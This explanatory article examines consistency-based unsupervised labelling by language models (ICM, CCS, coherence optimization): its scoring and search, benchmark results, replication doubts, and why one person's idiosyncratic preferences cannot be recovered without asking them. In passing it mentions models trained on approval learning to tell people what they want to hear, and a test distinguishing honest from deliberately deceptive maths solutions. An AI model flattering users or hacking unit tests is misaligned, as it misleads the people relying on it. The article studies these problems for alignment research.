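# Limits of consistency-based labelling by language models: personal, contested and poorly represented concepts

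## How a language model labels data without human answers

Consistency-based labelling methods get a language model to label a dataset without being given the right answers. They search for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model's own predictions, then treat that set as correct. They are a form of unsupervised elicitation, which tries, without outside labels, to get a model to perform a task it can already do. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced the best-known method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). On several benchmarks, ICM does about as well as training on correct answers. On other tasks its labels are no better than guesses, typically because the intended answers depend on one person's taste, because people disagree about them, or because the model represents another concept more strongly than the intended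 one.

### Base models, labels and reward models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant, so it continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly supplied George W. Bush's name, but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties, because it had not been trained to answer and stop.

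Developers usually adapt a base model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. For a classification task, each example has a label, such as "True" or "False" for a claimed solution to a maths problem. A golden label is the answer that a benchmark (a standard test set) counts as correct. The benchmark's creators supply these labels, which for some tasks record a majority opinion rather than a fact.

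Open-ended tasks such as answering questions politely have no single correct output to imitate, so developers often first train a reward model, which scores outputs. They then use its scores to train another model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. As Lambert explains, the training data for a reward model usually consists of pairs of responses with a human's choice between them. The reward model learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores, put through a logistic function, gives the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. If the choices in the data are systematically wrong, the scores will be wrong in the same way.

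### Why look for labels without people

Human labels are expensive and, more importantly, people cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one on some tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A task can be fuzzy without being hard to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exact criteria for what counts as a bus, yet people are good at spotting one in a photograph. Deciding what a body of safety experiments implies about an AI system's future behaviour is also fuzzy, but people's judgement there may fail without anyone noticing.

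Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the blog post that accompanied their paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues warn that developers might train models to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. Developers could train on easier tasks and rely on the model to carry the skill over to harder ones, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Consistency-based labelling instead leaves human judgement out of the labels. It assumes that base models, by predicting enormous amounts of human text, have already formed usable representations of notions like truth, correctness and helpfulness. If so, fine-tuning only needs to bring out an ability the model already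 has. Lambert holds a version of this view but limits it to light fine-tuning, because the much heavier reinforcement learning used to train current leading models probably does more than bring out existing abilities.

Before ICM, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed using consistency in place of human answers. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text, rather than its outputs. For each yes-no question, CCS forms two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". It subtracts the average hidden state of each group to remove the difference made by the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Then it fits a small classifier, or probe, that turns each hidden state into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the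 "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. One penalty, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Another, min(p⁺, p⁻)², keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly with a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the true labels. The penalties do not determine whether a high output from the probe means true or false, so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

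### The score that ICM maximises

ICM defines a score for every possible labelling of a dataset, then searches for a labelling that scores high. Wen and colleagues build the score from two parts.

The first part is mutual predictability. Take one example out of the labelled dataset D, put all the others into the model's prompt with their labels, and read off the probability that the model gives to the missing label. Do this for every example in turn and add up the logarithms:

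P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the rest, which tends to happen when the labels all follow one concept that the model can pick up. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes mutual predictability as an easier-to-compute proxy for coherence, which is the log-probability of all the labels together.

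On its own this part has an easy way out. If every example carries the label "True", the model will predict "True" for the next one with great confidence, and the sum will be high although the labels contain no information. The second part of the score, logical consistency, exists to block this. It counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

where c is 1 if the two labels conflict and 0 if they do not. The rules are simple ones. Two solutions to the same maths problem cannot both be "True" if they reach different final answers. In a comparison task, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be "True". The full score is

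U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

with α setting the weight of the first part against the second. In the experiments α started at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. At 50 the penalty is light: a contradictory pair, which the double sum counts twice, costs as much as a drop of 0.04 in P(D).

The rules matter more on some tasks than on others. When the researchers removed them, the search on a comparison dataset almost always ended up giving every example the same label. This rarely happened on a dataset of factual claims, where accuracy fell only moderately.

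### A worked example

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing the checks without doing the job.) Four statements with two possible labels each give sixteen labellings. The example treats each pair as having exactly one true member, so statements 1 and 2 must differ, and so must 3 and 4. This is slightly stronger than forbidding two "True" labels, and it has to be, because otherwise calling everything "False" would break no rule. Four labellings survive:

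- honesty and correct code are the harmless choices;
- lying and hacking are;
- honesty and hacking are;
- lying and correct code are.

None of the four labellings contains a contradiction, so the choice between them depends on mutual predictability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model gives each label in the first labelling a probability of 0.9, given the other three. Then P(D) is 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.4. In the two mixed labellings the pairs follow opposite patterns, so the probability of each label might be 0.2 and the sum about −6.4. The fully reversed labelling comes closer to the first, because it gives exactly the answers one would expect if the question were which act is more harmful. The model might give each of its labels a probability of 0.6, for a sum of about −2.0. This labelling scores lower than the first only because the statements use the word "harmless",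 which the model learned in training to associate with honesty rather than lying.

### The search

A dataset of 2,000 true-or-false examples has 2 to the power of 2,000 possible labellings, too many to score. ICM therefore builds a labelling step by step, using a procedure that resembles simulated annealing, a standard search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on and fewer later.

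The search begins with a handful of examples, typically eight, and gives them random labels. Wen and colleagues found that starting with random labels on the whole dataset often trapped the search in a bad solution, while starting with none left the model without enough context to see what the task was. After that the algorithm repeats the same steps:

1. It picks an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that stand in some logical relation to labelled ones get extra weight, for instance a hundred times the usual.
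2. It gives the example whichever label the model finds most probable in light of all the current labels.
3. It repairs contradictions. For a conflicting pair, the algorithm goes through the label combinations that the rules allow, finds the one with the highest score, and adopts it if it improves on the current score.
4. It compares the new score with the old. If the score has risen, the new labels stay. If it has fallen by an amount Δ, they stay with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines as the search goes on.

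The paper's example of the repair step uses sums. Suppose the algorithm has already marked "5 + 5 = 8" as true and now draws "5 + 5 = 10". They cannot both be true. Keeping the old label and rejecting the new claim gives a score of −8.3, while reversing the old label gives −0.3, so the algorithm reverses it. Because the repair comes before the decision in step 4, a correct new label can overturn earlier wrong ones.

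Step 4 favours examples on which the model is confident. Every log-probability is negative, so a new example lowers P(D) unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. Under the formulas as printed, with α at 50 and the other labels' probabilities unchanged, a new label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3. At the starting temperature of 10, the search keeps that label about 59% of the time. A label with a probability of 0.5 lowers the score by 34.7 and is kept about 3% of the time. By the thousandth step the temperature has fallen to about 1.3, and the search would keep even the 0.9 label less than 2% of the time unless it made the other labels easier to predict.

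The random start seems to do little lasting harm. When researchers deliberately made all the initial labels wrong in a test with a small Llama model, final accuracy dropped only moderately, since later steps can revisit and correct early labels. After the search ends, developers fine-tune the base model on the labels as they would on human answers.

### How well it works

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks, each recast as a true-or-false task. In TruthfulQA, the model classifies proposed answers to questions that often elicit common misconceptions as correct or incorrect. In GSM8K, it classifies worked solutions to grade-school maths problems in the same way. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses to a user's request. They used the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two.

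The table shows test accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on labels from different sources, using figures from the paper's January 2026 revision. The "GPT-4o" column uses labels from an OpenAI chat model, chosen by majority vote over ten answers. The CCS column shows results for the best probe the researchers could find on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training examples | ICM labels | Benchmark's own training labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
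|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 2,560 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca | 2,048 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |

On the first two benchmarks, ICM comes within about a point of golden labels, which is roughly the variation between runs. The base models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K when asked the same questions without examples. The search therefore brought out a good deal of ability that the models hadn't shown when simply asked the questions.

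Each training pair in Alpaca carries the choice of a single human annotator, but for the test set Wen and colleagues took the majority of four human judgements as the golden label. On Alpaca, "better than human labels" therefore means only that ICM predicted a small group's majority better than a model trained on individual, noisier choices did. The result is useful, but it concerns agreement with what several people tend to prefer, which favours a method that draws on what a model has learned about helpfulness in general.

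The researchers also tested whether ICM's labels work better for fine-tuning than other labels of the same accuracy. They corrupted golden labels at random until the accuracy matched that of the ICM labels, and fine-tuning on the corrupted labels gave clearly worse results. They attribute this to ICM's labels being closer to the model's own concept of a correct answer. If they are right, ICM's mistakes agree with that concept rather than being random, so a check for consistency will not find them.

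There are also reasons to be cautious about Wen and colleagues' benchmark results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), could not reproduce them with the official code, came close to them with simpler methods, and found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA had used the true labels. Wen and colleagues also report good results beyond the three benchmarks, on guessing the gender of a blog post's author and on training a chat assistant without human preference labels.

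### The limits its authors state

As Wen and colleagues present it, ICM still needs people to describe the task or write the principles that a model should follow, and it gives only limited control over the resulting behaviour. The original version also fails on long inputs because all the labelled examples must fit into one prompt. In the revised paper, Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the data into parts, fine-tuning a model on all but one part, and using that model to relabel the part left out.

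The other limit, which is harder to fix by engineering, is that ICM cannot elicit a skill or concept unless it is "salient" to the base model. The paper explains this word mostly by example, but it seems to mean that the model must readily use the concept to make sense of a set of labels, given the examples and the task description. In a test designed to show this, ICM did no better than chance at picking the "better" poem, which was always the one that mentioned the sun. The task description asked only which poem was better.

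## Which concept the search for consistent labels finds

In most datasets, several labellings would score high in ICM's search, each based on a different concept. In the sun-poem test, labels based on general poem quality would have been as free of contradictions as labels based on the sun, and a model shown enough of either kind could probably have predicted the rest. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of salience, but salience needs a more exact definition before it can explain which labelling the search finds.

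### A definition of salience

Language models can learn a task from solved examples in the prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many describe it as inferring a hidden concept from the examples. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reviews this research and discusses whether a given set of examples fits only one concept or several.

On this view, the model's prediction is a weighted average over concepts:

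P(label | example, earlier labels) = Σ_c w(c) · P(label | example, c)

Here w(c) is the weight of concept c, which rises or falls with how well c would have predicted the earlier labels. A concept's salience is its weight when the model has seen only the task description and the unlabelled examples.

A concept's salience is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the setting. For example, adding "judge by whether the poem mentions the sun" to the prompt would make the sun more salient. The less salient a concept is, the more labels the model needs before it predicts the rest according to that concept.

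The definition is useful, but it is an idealisation that real models fit only roughly. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, giving every example in the prompt the same label cut accuracy to 12% or less. When the examples were labelled with a mixture of five nonsense words, a model put 42–67% of its probability on those words and under 0.2% on an ordinary answer such as "dog". A reasoner weighing up concepts would have treated the nonsense words as uninformative.

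### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of what a model "knows" often run together five properties of a concept:

- It is represented if the model's internal states track the distinction.
- It is decodable if a probe can recover it from those states.
- It is named if the task description asks for it.
- It is salient if it has a high weight before the model sees any labels.
- It is wanted if it is the concept that the people using the method have in mind.

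The table below applies them to the sun-poem test. Its entries are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| Concept | Represented | Decodable by a simple probe | Named | Salient | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General poem quality | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mentions the sun | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Is the longer poem | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Is ironic | yes | no | no | no | no |

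For any two of the properties, at least one of these four concepts has one without the other. General quality has every property except being wanted. The sun is represented and decodable, but neither named nor salient. Length could be salient without being named, if the model leans towards longer poems when it judges quality. Irony might be represented but not decodable, if the model tracks it in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read.

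Wen and colleagues found that on Alpaca, the best CCS probe did barely better than chance, and far worse than the same base model fine-tuned on ICM's labels. CCS accuracy also varied a lot with which layer's states the probe used. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Naming a concept in the prompt does not guarantee that it is salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that most methods they tested followed political leaning even when the prompt specified factual accuracy.

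### Coherence as the probability of a whole set of labels

The most developed theory of why searching for consistent labels should work comes from Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence by having the model predict the labels one after another and adding up the logarithms:

coherence = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

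Under the ordinary rules of probability, this sum equals the log-probability of all the labels together, whatever their order. Mutual predictability is similar, but it predicts each label from all the others rather than only the earlier ones.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with two questions: which sauce do you use on burgers, and which do you use for French fries? Suppose the model gives the possible pairs of answers these probabilities (the original has tiny values in place of the zeros):

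| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

When each question is considered alone, mustard is a more probable answer than mayo for burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more probable than mayo for fries. But mayo for both has a probability of 0.3 and a coherence of −1.74, while mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries has a probability of 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51. Maximising coherence selects the answers that go together, even if neither is the most probable answer to its own question.

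Coherence can also be read as description length. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits needed to write the labels down for someone who has the model. With two options, labels without any pattern need about one bit each, while labels that follow a familiar rule need much less, because the reader can guess most of the remaining labels once the rule is clear.

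This reading assumes that the order of the labels doesn't matter, but for actual language models it does. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a condition that any system following the rules of probability must meet when order is irrelevant. The models met it over short sequences but deviated from it over longer ones. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that reordering examples changes individual predictions, but argues that the total description length can stay close to the ideal if the predictions stay close to the ideal predictions. In that case the theory is a reasonable approximation, although Qiu and colleagues have no formal bound on the error.

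They also offer some evidence that coherence carries information about truth. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A far smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions gained more probability than the deceptive ones when the model scored related solutions together. It is not yet known whether this method would detect deception that nobody had prompted for.

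### How many outside labels the theory requires

The main guarantee applies when people do supply some labels. Suppose they give the right answers for N examples drawn at random. A labelling may match those N answers by luck and be wrong elsewhere, and this becomes likelier the more labellings one is prepared to consider. Qiu and colleagues deal with this by demanding more evidence for incoherent labellings. Their procedure picks the labelling with the highest accuracy on the N examples minus a penalty, which grows as coherence falls. The true labels match all N examples, so the winner must do at least as well as they do after the penalty. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

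accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

G is the optimality gap, which measures how improbable the true labels are under the model:

G = −2 · (coherence of the true labels) + log₂ e

The last term is a constant of about 1.44. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires the expression under the root to be at most 0.01. Each bit of coherence that the true labels lack adds 2 to G, and so adds 400 to the number of outside labels needed. A model can still learn an unusual concept, but only if people provide enough of these labels.

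According to another theorem, the best model for measuring coherence is, in a certain sense, the one whose probabilities come closest to the process that generates the true labels. Qiu and colleagues argue that in practice this is a pretrained language model, because it has learned from the largest available sample of text.

They acknowledge that this establishes little. The theorem shows which model maximises a lower bound on accuracy, but actual accuracy can be far above that bound. The theorem covers the worst outcomes, those with very small δ, so another method could do better in typical cases. They also have not directly compared coherence with other ways of penalising complicated labellings.

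The most important limit for ICM is that N is zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining can stand in for the missing labels, because a model's predictions already reflect the text it learned from, but they give a heuristic argument, not a proof. The conjecture is plausible for arithmetic, which appears throughout that text, but much less so for one person's liking for the sun, which probably appears nowhere in it.

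The theory also doesn't show that the most coherent labelling is the true one. Qiu and colleagues consider whether the search might settle on something like a conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining gives most such theories low coherence, because they contradict much of what the model has learned. They add that the true labels must be more coherent than the average labelling drawn from the model; otherwise, the search may converge on labels that are coherent but false. It remains open whether pretraining narrows the options to a single answer. On matters of taste, the wrong labelling may not contradict anything in the model.

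### Two concepts with nearly the same score

Mutual predictability, which ICM actually uses, is less sensitive to salience than coherence is. An invented example shows how large the difference can be.

A model has to label the better poem in each of 20 pairs. It gives a weight of 0.99 to the concept of quality and 0.01 to the concept of mentioning the sun. The two concepts give the same answer for ten pairs and opposite answers for the other ten. Under either concept, each label has a 0.95 probability of matching that concept's answer.

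The labels that follow quality throughout have a joint probability of about 0.99 × 0.95²⁰, or 0.355, which is a coherence of −1.5 bits. The labels that follow the sun throughout have a joint probability of about 0.01 × 0.95²⁰, or 0.0036, which is −8.1 bits. The quality labels are more coherent by 6.6 bits, which corresponds to odds of 99 to 1.

Almost all of this difference comes from the first few pairs on which the concepts disagree. The first sun label on such a pair has a probability of only about 6%, because the model predicts labels based on quality. The probability rises to 19% for the second, 76% for the third and 94% for the fourth. After that, the model is in effect predicting labels based on the sun instead.

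Mutual predictability leaves out those early, low-probability predictions. It scores each label given the other 19, which include at least nine pairs on which the concepts disagree. These leave less than a billionth of the weight on the wrong concept. Every label therefore gets a probability of about 0.95, and the total is 20 × log₂ 0.95, or about −1.5 bits, for both the quality labels and the sun labels. ICM multiplies this part of the score by 50, but the difference between the two labellings is still negligible. Logical consistency cannot break the tie, because neither labelling contains a contradiction.

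| | Quality labels | Sun labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (bits) | −1.5 | −8.1 |
| Mutual predictability (bits) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 |

In the sauces example, mutual predictability can even be higher for less probable answers. Mayo with both foods scores 0, the maximum, because each answer makes the other certain, while mustard with ketchup scores −2. If the probability of the mayo pair is cut from 0.3 to 0.01 and the rest is shared equally among the other four pairs, these two scores stay the same, although the coherence of the mayo pair drops to −6.6.

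Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures roughly agree when extra context stops changing the model's predictions. In the poem example, the predictions settle after about four disagreements, but everything that favours quality over the sun comes from the predictions before that point. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a remedy for a weakness of CCS, namely that many prominent features of a dataset can satisfy logical consistency. Mutual predictability helps against features that make labels hard to predict from one another, but it does little against a rival concept that the model can apply just as reliably as the intended one.

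Statisticians have met the same problem when estimating the proportions in which two groups are mixed. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) uses a measure related to the relative probabilities of nearby outcomes. The measure identified the right proportions when the groups overlapped, but it was almost the same for every proportion when they lay far apart. Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, can still get the proportions right, according to *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026). They train at many levels of noise, including levels at which the groups overlap. The counterpart for labelling would be to score predictions made from few labels as well as from many, as coherence does.

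### How the starting point and the path decide

If the final scores are tied, the outcome depends on where the search begins and which examples it draws. Each label on a disputed pair multiplies the odds between the two concepts by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Quality starts ahead by 99 to 1, so sun overtakes it with two more labels in its favour than quality has. With eight randomly chosen pairs and random labels, the kind of start that ICM typically uses, sun overtakes quality about 23% of the time.

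Chance also partly determines what the search does after the start. Suppose the start contains two disputed pairs, both with sun labels. If the search next draws a new disputed pair, it adds a third sun label, and the sun concept becomes hard to displace. If it revisits one of the first two, only the other pair's sun label remains as evidence, so quality is again the likelier concept and the revisited label flips. Either move raises the score, so the search keeps whichever one it happens to make.

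Salience therefore matters in ICM mostly through the early steps of the search, when the model has few labels to go on, and hardly at all through the final score. This fits the sun-poem result. If the search usually ends up labelling poems by general quality, which has nothing to do with the sun, its labels will agree with the intended ones about half the time.

Scoring labellings by coherence would favour the quality labels, but a search could still get stuck on the sun labels. To reach the quality labels one change at a time, it would have to pass through mixed labellings about 100,000 times less probable than the sun labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that their search method samples labellings in the right proportions in the long run, but acknowledge that this can take very long when several separate labellings are each much more probable than those around them.

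In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a search for consistent answers settled on a pattern that nobody would have chosen. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then repeatedly answered each one again in light of its other answers. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results in the same direction.

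### Where the signal comes from

If the final score often can't distinguish between concepts, something else must explain why ICM does well on standard benchmarks. To find out what, Shrivastava and colleagues built simpler methods from ICM's ingredients that don't explicitly use mutual predictability. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the base model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples in the prompt.

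Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so the gain must come from seeing what the task looks like and which answers it allows. *Beyond Prediction* similarly describes earlier work as showing that models can recognise a task they already know from examples without true labels, but need true labels to learn a new rule.

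Random labels were not enough on every task. On GSM8K, the model scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. When guessing the gender of a blog post's author, it did significantly worse with randomly labelled examples than with no examples. Bootstrapping helped on this task. The researchers collected the model's own predictions, used them as the examples in the next round of prompts, and repeated the process. One round was enough to match the results from correctly labelled examples.

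Combining bootstrapping with logical consistency closed 83–100% of the gap on the three main benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuned models, although correct labels give better results when the training set is much larger. Labelling 1,000 examples with this combination took about 40 minutes, whereas ICM needed hours for 256 because it recomputes the prediction for every existing label each time it considers a new one.

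Part of this signal comes from people, who have to tell the algorithm which labels exclude each other. On TruthfulQA, this reveals information about the true labels, because the consistency rule groups all the answers to a question that have the same true label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all count as wrong answers, so the rule requires the model to accept all four or reject all four. A model that is sure about London will then label Saint Petersburg correctly too, even if it knows nothing about Saint Petersburg. The rule for Alpaca doesn't reveal this kind of information.

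When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM itself, with settings that its developers confirmed, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Knowing when to stop the search at its peak would require correct labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without. These failures suggest that a search of this kind can move away from the intended concept after finding it, though they don't prove that the published results were wrong.

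The two groups disagree about which ingredient matters most. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important, since removing logical consistency often left ICM's best results intact and mainly made collapses more common. Shrivastava and colleagues single out bootstrapping and consistency. Their experiments show that on these benchmarks one can get most of the benefit without calculating mutual predictability. As they point out, this doesn't show that mutual predictability is irrelevant, because a label that the model predicts from existing labels will usually fit well with them, so bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability without aiming to.

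Fabien Roger, who worked on both projects, has moved towards the second view. Roger first tried a version of ICM's idea on probes. It did almost as well as training on correct answers, and Roger thought that consistency and mutual predictability together might be important. In later tests, the much simpler CCS did about as well on the same kind of data, and Roger became more sceptical that mutual predictability accounts for ICM's success.

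The simplest explanation is that the base model and the task description had already made the intended concept the most salient one. Nearly any method that showed the model the task's format and removed contradictions would then have found it. The benchmarks made this easy because, as Shrivastava and colleagues note, their labels were roughly balanced, every example had a definite answer, and no common feature was more salient than the right answer.

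## Why one person's preferences cannot be recovered without asking

An idiosyncratic preference is one that nobody could infer from what people in general prefer. ICM cannot find such a preference, and neither can any other method that gets no information from the person who has it. A better scoring function or a longer search would not help, because the method has no information that would reveal the preference.

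### The sun-poem test in full

To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined that they especially liked poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, write pairs of poems, and used prompts and filters to make sure exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as the better one, but the task description did not mention the sun. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model, ICM did no better than random guessing.

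Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible, so the failure illustrates a limit they already expected. They plot the result but give no number in the text for the accuracy or for the spread between runs, which would help show how the search was labelling the poems. If every run scored about 50%, the search was probably using something unrelated to the sun, such as general quality. If some runs scored close to 100% and others close to 0%, it was separating the sun poems from the rest, but chance determined which group it labelled as better. A single answer from the person could correct the labels in the second case but would do little in the first.

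The result also depended on how Llama judges poems. If labels based on quality had favoured the sun poem in 70% of the pairs, ICM would have scored 70% without learning anything about the person. The same labels would have been 30% accurate for someone who disliked the sun.

### The argument and its premises

The argument behind the test has two premises:

1. The labels depend only on the inputs, the task description (including any consistency rules), the model and chance.
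2. The person's preference affects none of these.

If both are true, the labels carry no information about the preference. Suppose that one researcher likes sun poems, another dislikes them, and both give ICM the same pairs and the same task description. Both will get the same labels, apart from random differences that have nothing to do with their tastes. But the two researchers disagree about every pair, so each label is right for one of them and wrong for the other. If a fraction *a* of the labels is right for the first researcher, 1 − *a* is right for the second, and the average is

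½ · a + ½ · (1 − a) = ½

The argument holds regardless of how the method turns its inputs into labels. It applies to mutual predictability, coherence, probes such as CCS, and models much larger than Llama. It would also apply to a literary critic who was given the poems but told nothing about who would read them.

Collecting human answers does not solve the problem if nobody keeps track of who gave them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal responses and another who prefers casual ones. A reward model trained on both users' choices will score the two styles about equally, which satisfies neither user.

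### How information about the person can get in

The second premise has to rule out influence through other people who share the preference, as well as direct influence from the person. One reader's liking for clear writing did not shape the model, but the writing of many others who share it did, so the model can guess this preference correctly without any information about the reader. If 80% of people prefer the clearer of two texts and the labels always favour it, average accuracy across people will be 80%, but it will be 100% for the majority and 0% for everyone else. ICM's good result on Alpaca also reflects agreement with a majority, since the test labels record what most of a small group preferred.

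The training data may also contain text by or about the person. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 50 famous people, whose preferences GPT-4 simulated from public knowledge. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices 78% of the time. Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, then predicted these choices. Adding just the person's name to the prompt improved its predictions slightly, which suggests that Zephyr had seen text about these people in training. A description of the person's background and preferences helped more, but neither helped with the people whose preferences Zephyr predicted worst.

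A name would help even less if the person had published nothing and nobody had written about them. The sun preference is unusual because Wen and colleagues have described it publicly. A newer base model may have been trained on that description, but the prompt would still have to indicate that the preference applied.

A person's questions can also contain clues to their preferences. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on the choices of single individuals. These models also got better at predicting other people's choices on questions typical of those people, so a question apparently gives some information about the answer its author would like. The predictions did not improve on questions that people with opposing views might all ask, such as questions about politics or diet, where a model needs to know who is asking.

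The choice of examples can also provide information about a person's preference. A reader of the sun-poem dataset might notice that exactly one poem in every pair mentions the sun, and guess that this is what matters. That would leave only two possible labellings. But a person who disliked the sun could have used the same pairs, so the pairs don't show whether the person likes the sun, and a model's average accuracy for the two people is still 50%. If people who build such datasets usually like the feature they build them around, a model could do better by assuming that this person does too, but it would then be relying on common taste again.

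Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) show in *Whose Boat Does it Float?* that language models can explain a preference for either of two responses about equally well, so the pair alone does not show them which one a particular person chose. The researchers took pairs from existing datasets, each with one response that people had chosen and one they had rejected. For each response, they asked language models to write a persona, a short description of a person who would prefer it. GPT-4o then read the persona and picked the response such a person would choose. With personas from Llama 3.1 405B, it picked the intended response 91% of the time, and its accuracy was only 6 points lower for rejected responses than for chosen ones. Three doctoral students rated personas for both kinds of response as plausible, but thought those for rejected responses would fit somewhat fewer people.

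Finally, the people running the method can accidentally let in information about the person's preferences. If they choose the settings or the stopping point by checking accuracy against the person's answers, the labels no longer depend only on what the premises list. Wen and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the weight α without checking any correct labels. The usual way of scoring CCS lets some of this information in, because it keeps whichever interpretation of the probe is more accurate. If a probe had separated the sun poems from the others but called the wrong group better, switching the interpretation would have raised its accuracy from 0% to 100%, and the information needed for the switch would have come from the person.

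### How many answers the person has to give

The earlier example with two concepts, quality and the sun, gives a first estimate. An answer is informative only if the two concepts favour different poems. Each informative answer that favours the sun multiplies the odds of the sun by 19.

At the original starting weight of 1%, two such answers make the sun the likelier concept. If the starting weight is one in a million, four answers are not enough and the fifth raises the weight to 71%. In general, for a starting weight *w*, the person has to give more than

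log[(1 − w)/w] / log 19

informative answers. This number grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the weight. But if the starting weight is zero, no number of answers helps, since zero multiplied by 19 is still zero.

The estimate is sensitive to how consistent the person is. If answers match the person's preference only 70% of the time, each one changes the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and some point the wrong way. The table shows the lead that answers for the sun need over answers against it, and how many answers the person must give on average to reach that lead.

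| Starting weight of the sun concept | Lead needed, 95% consistent | Lead needed, 70% consistent | Average number of answers, 70% consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
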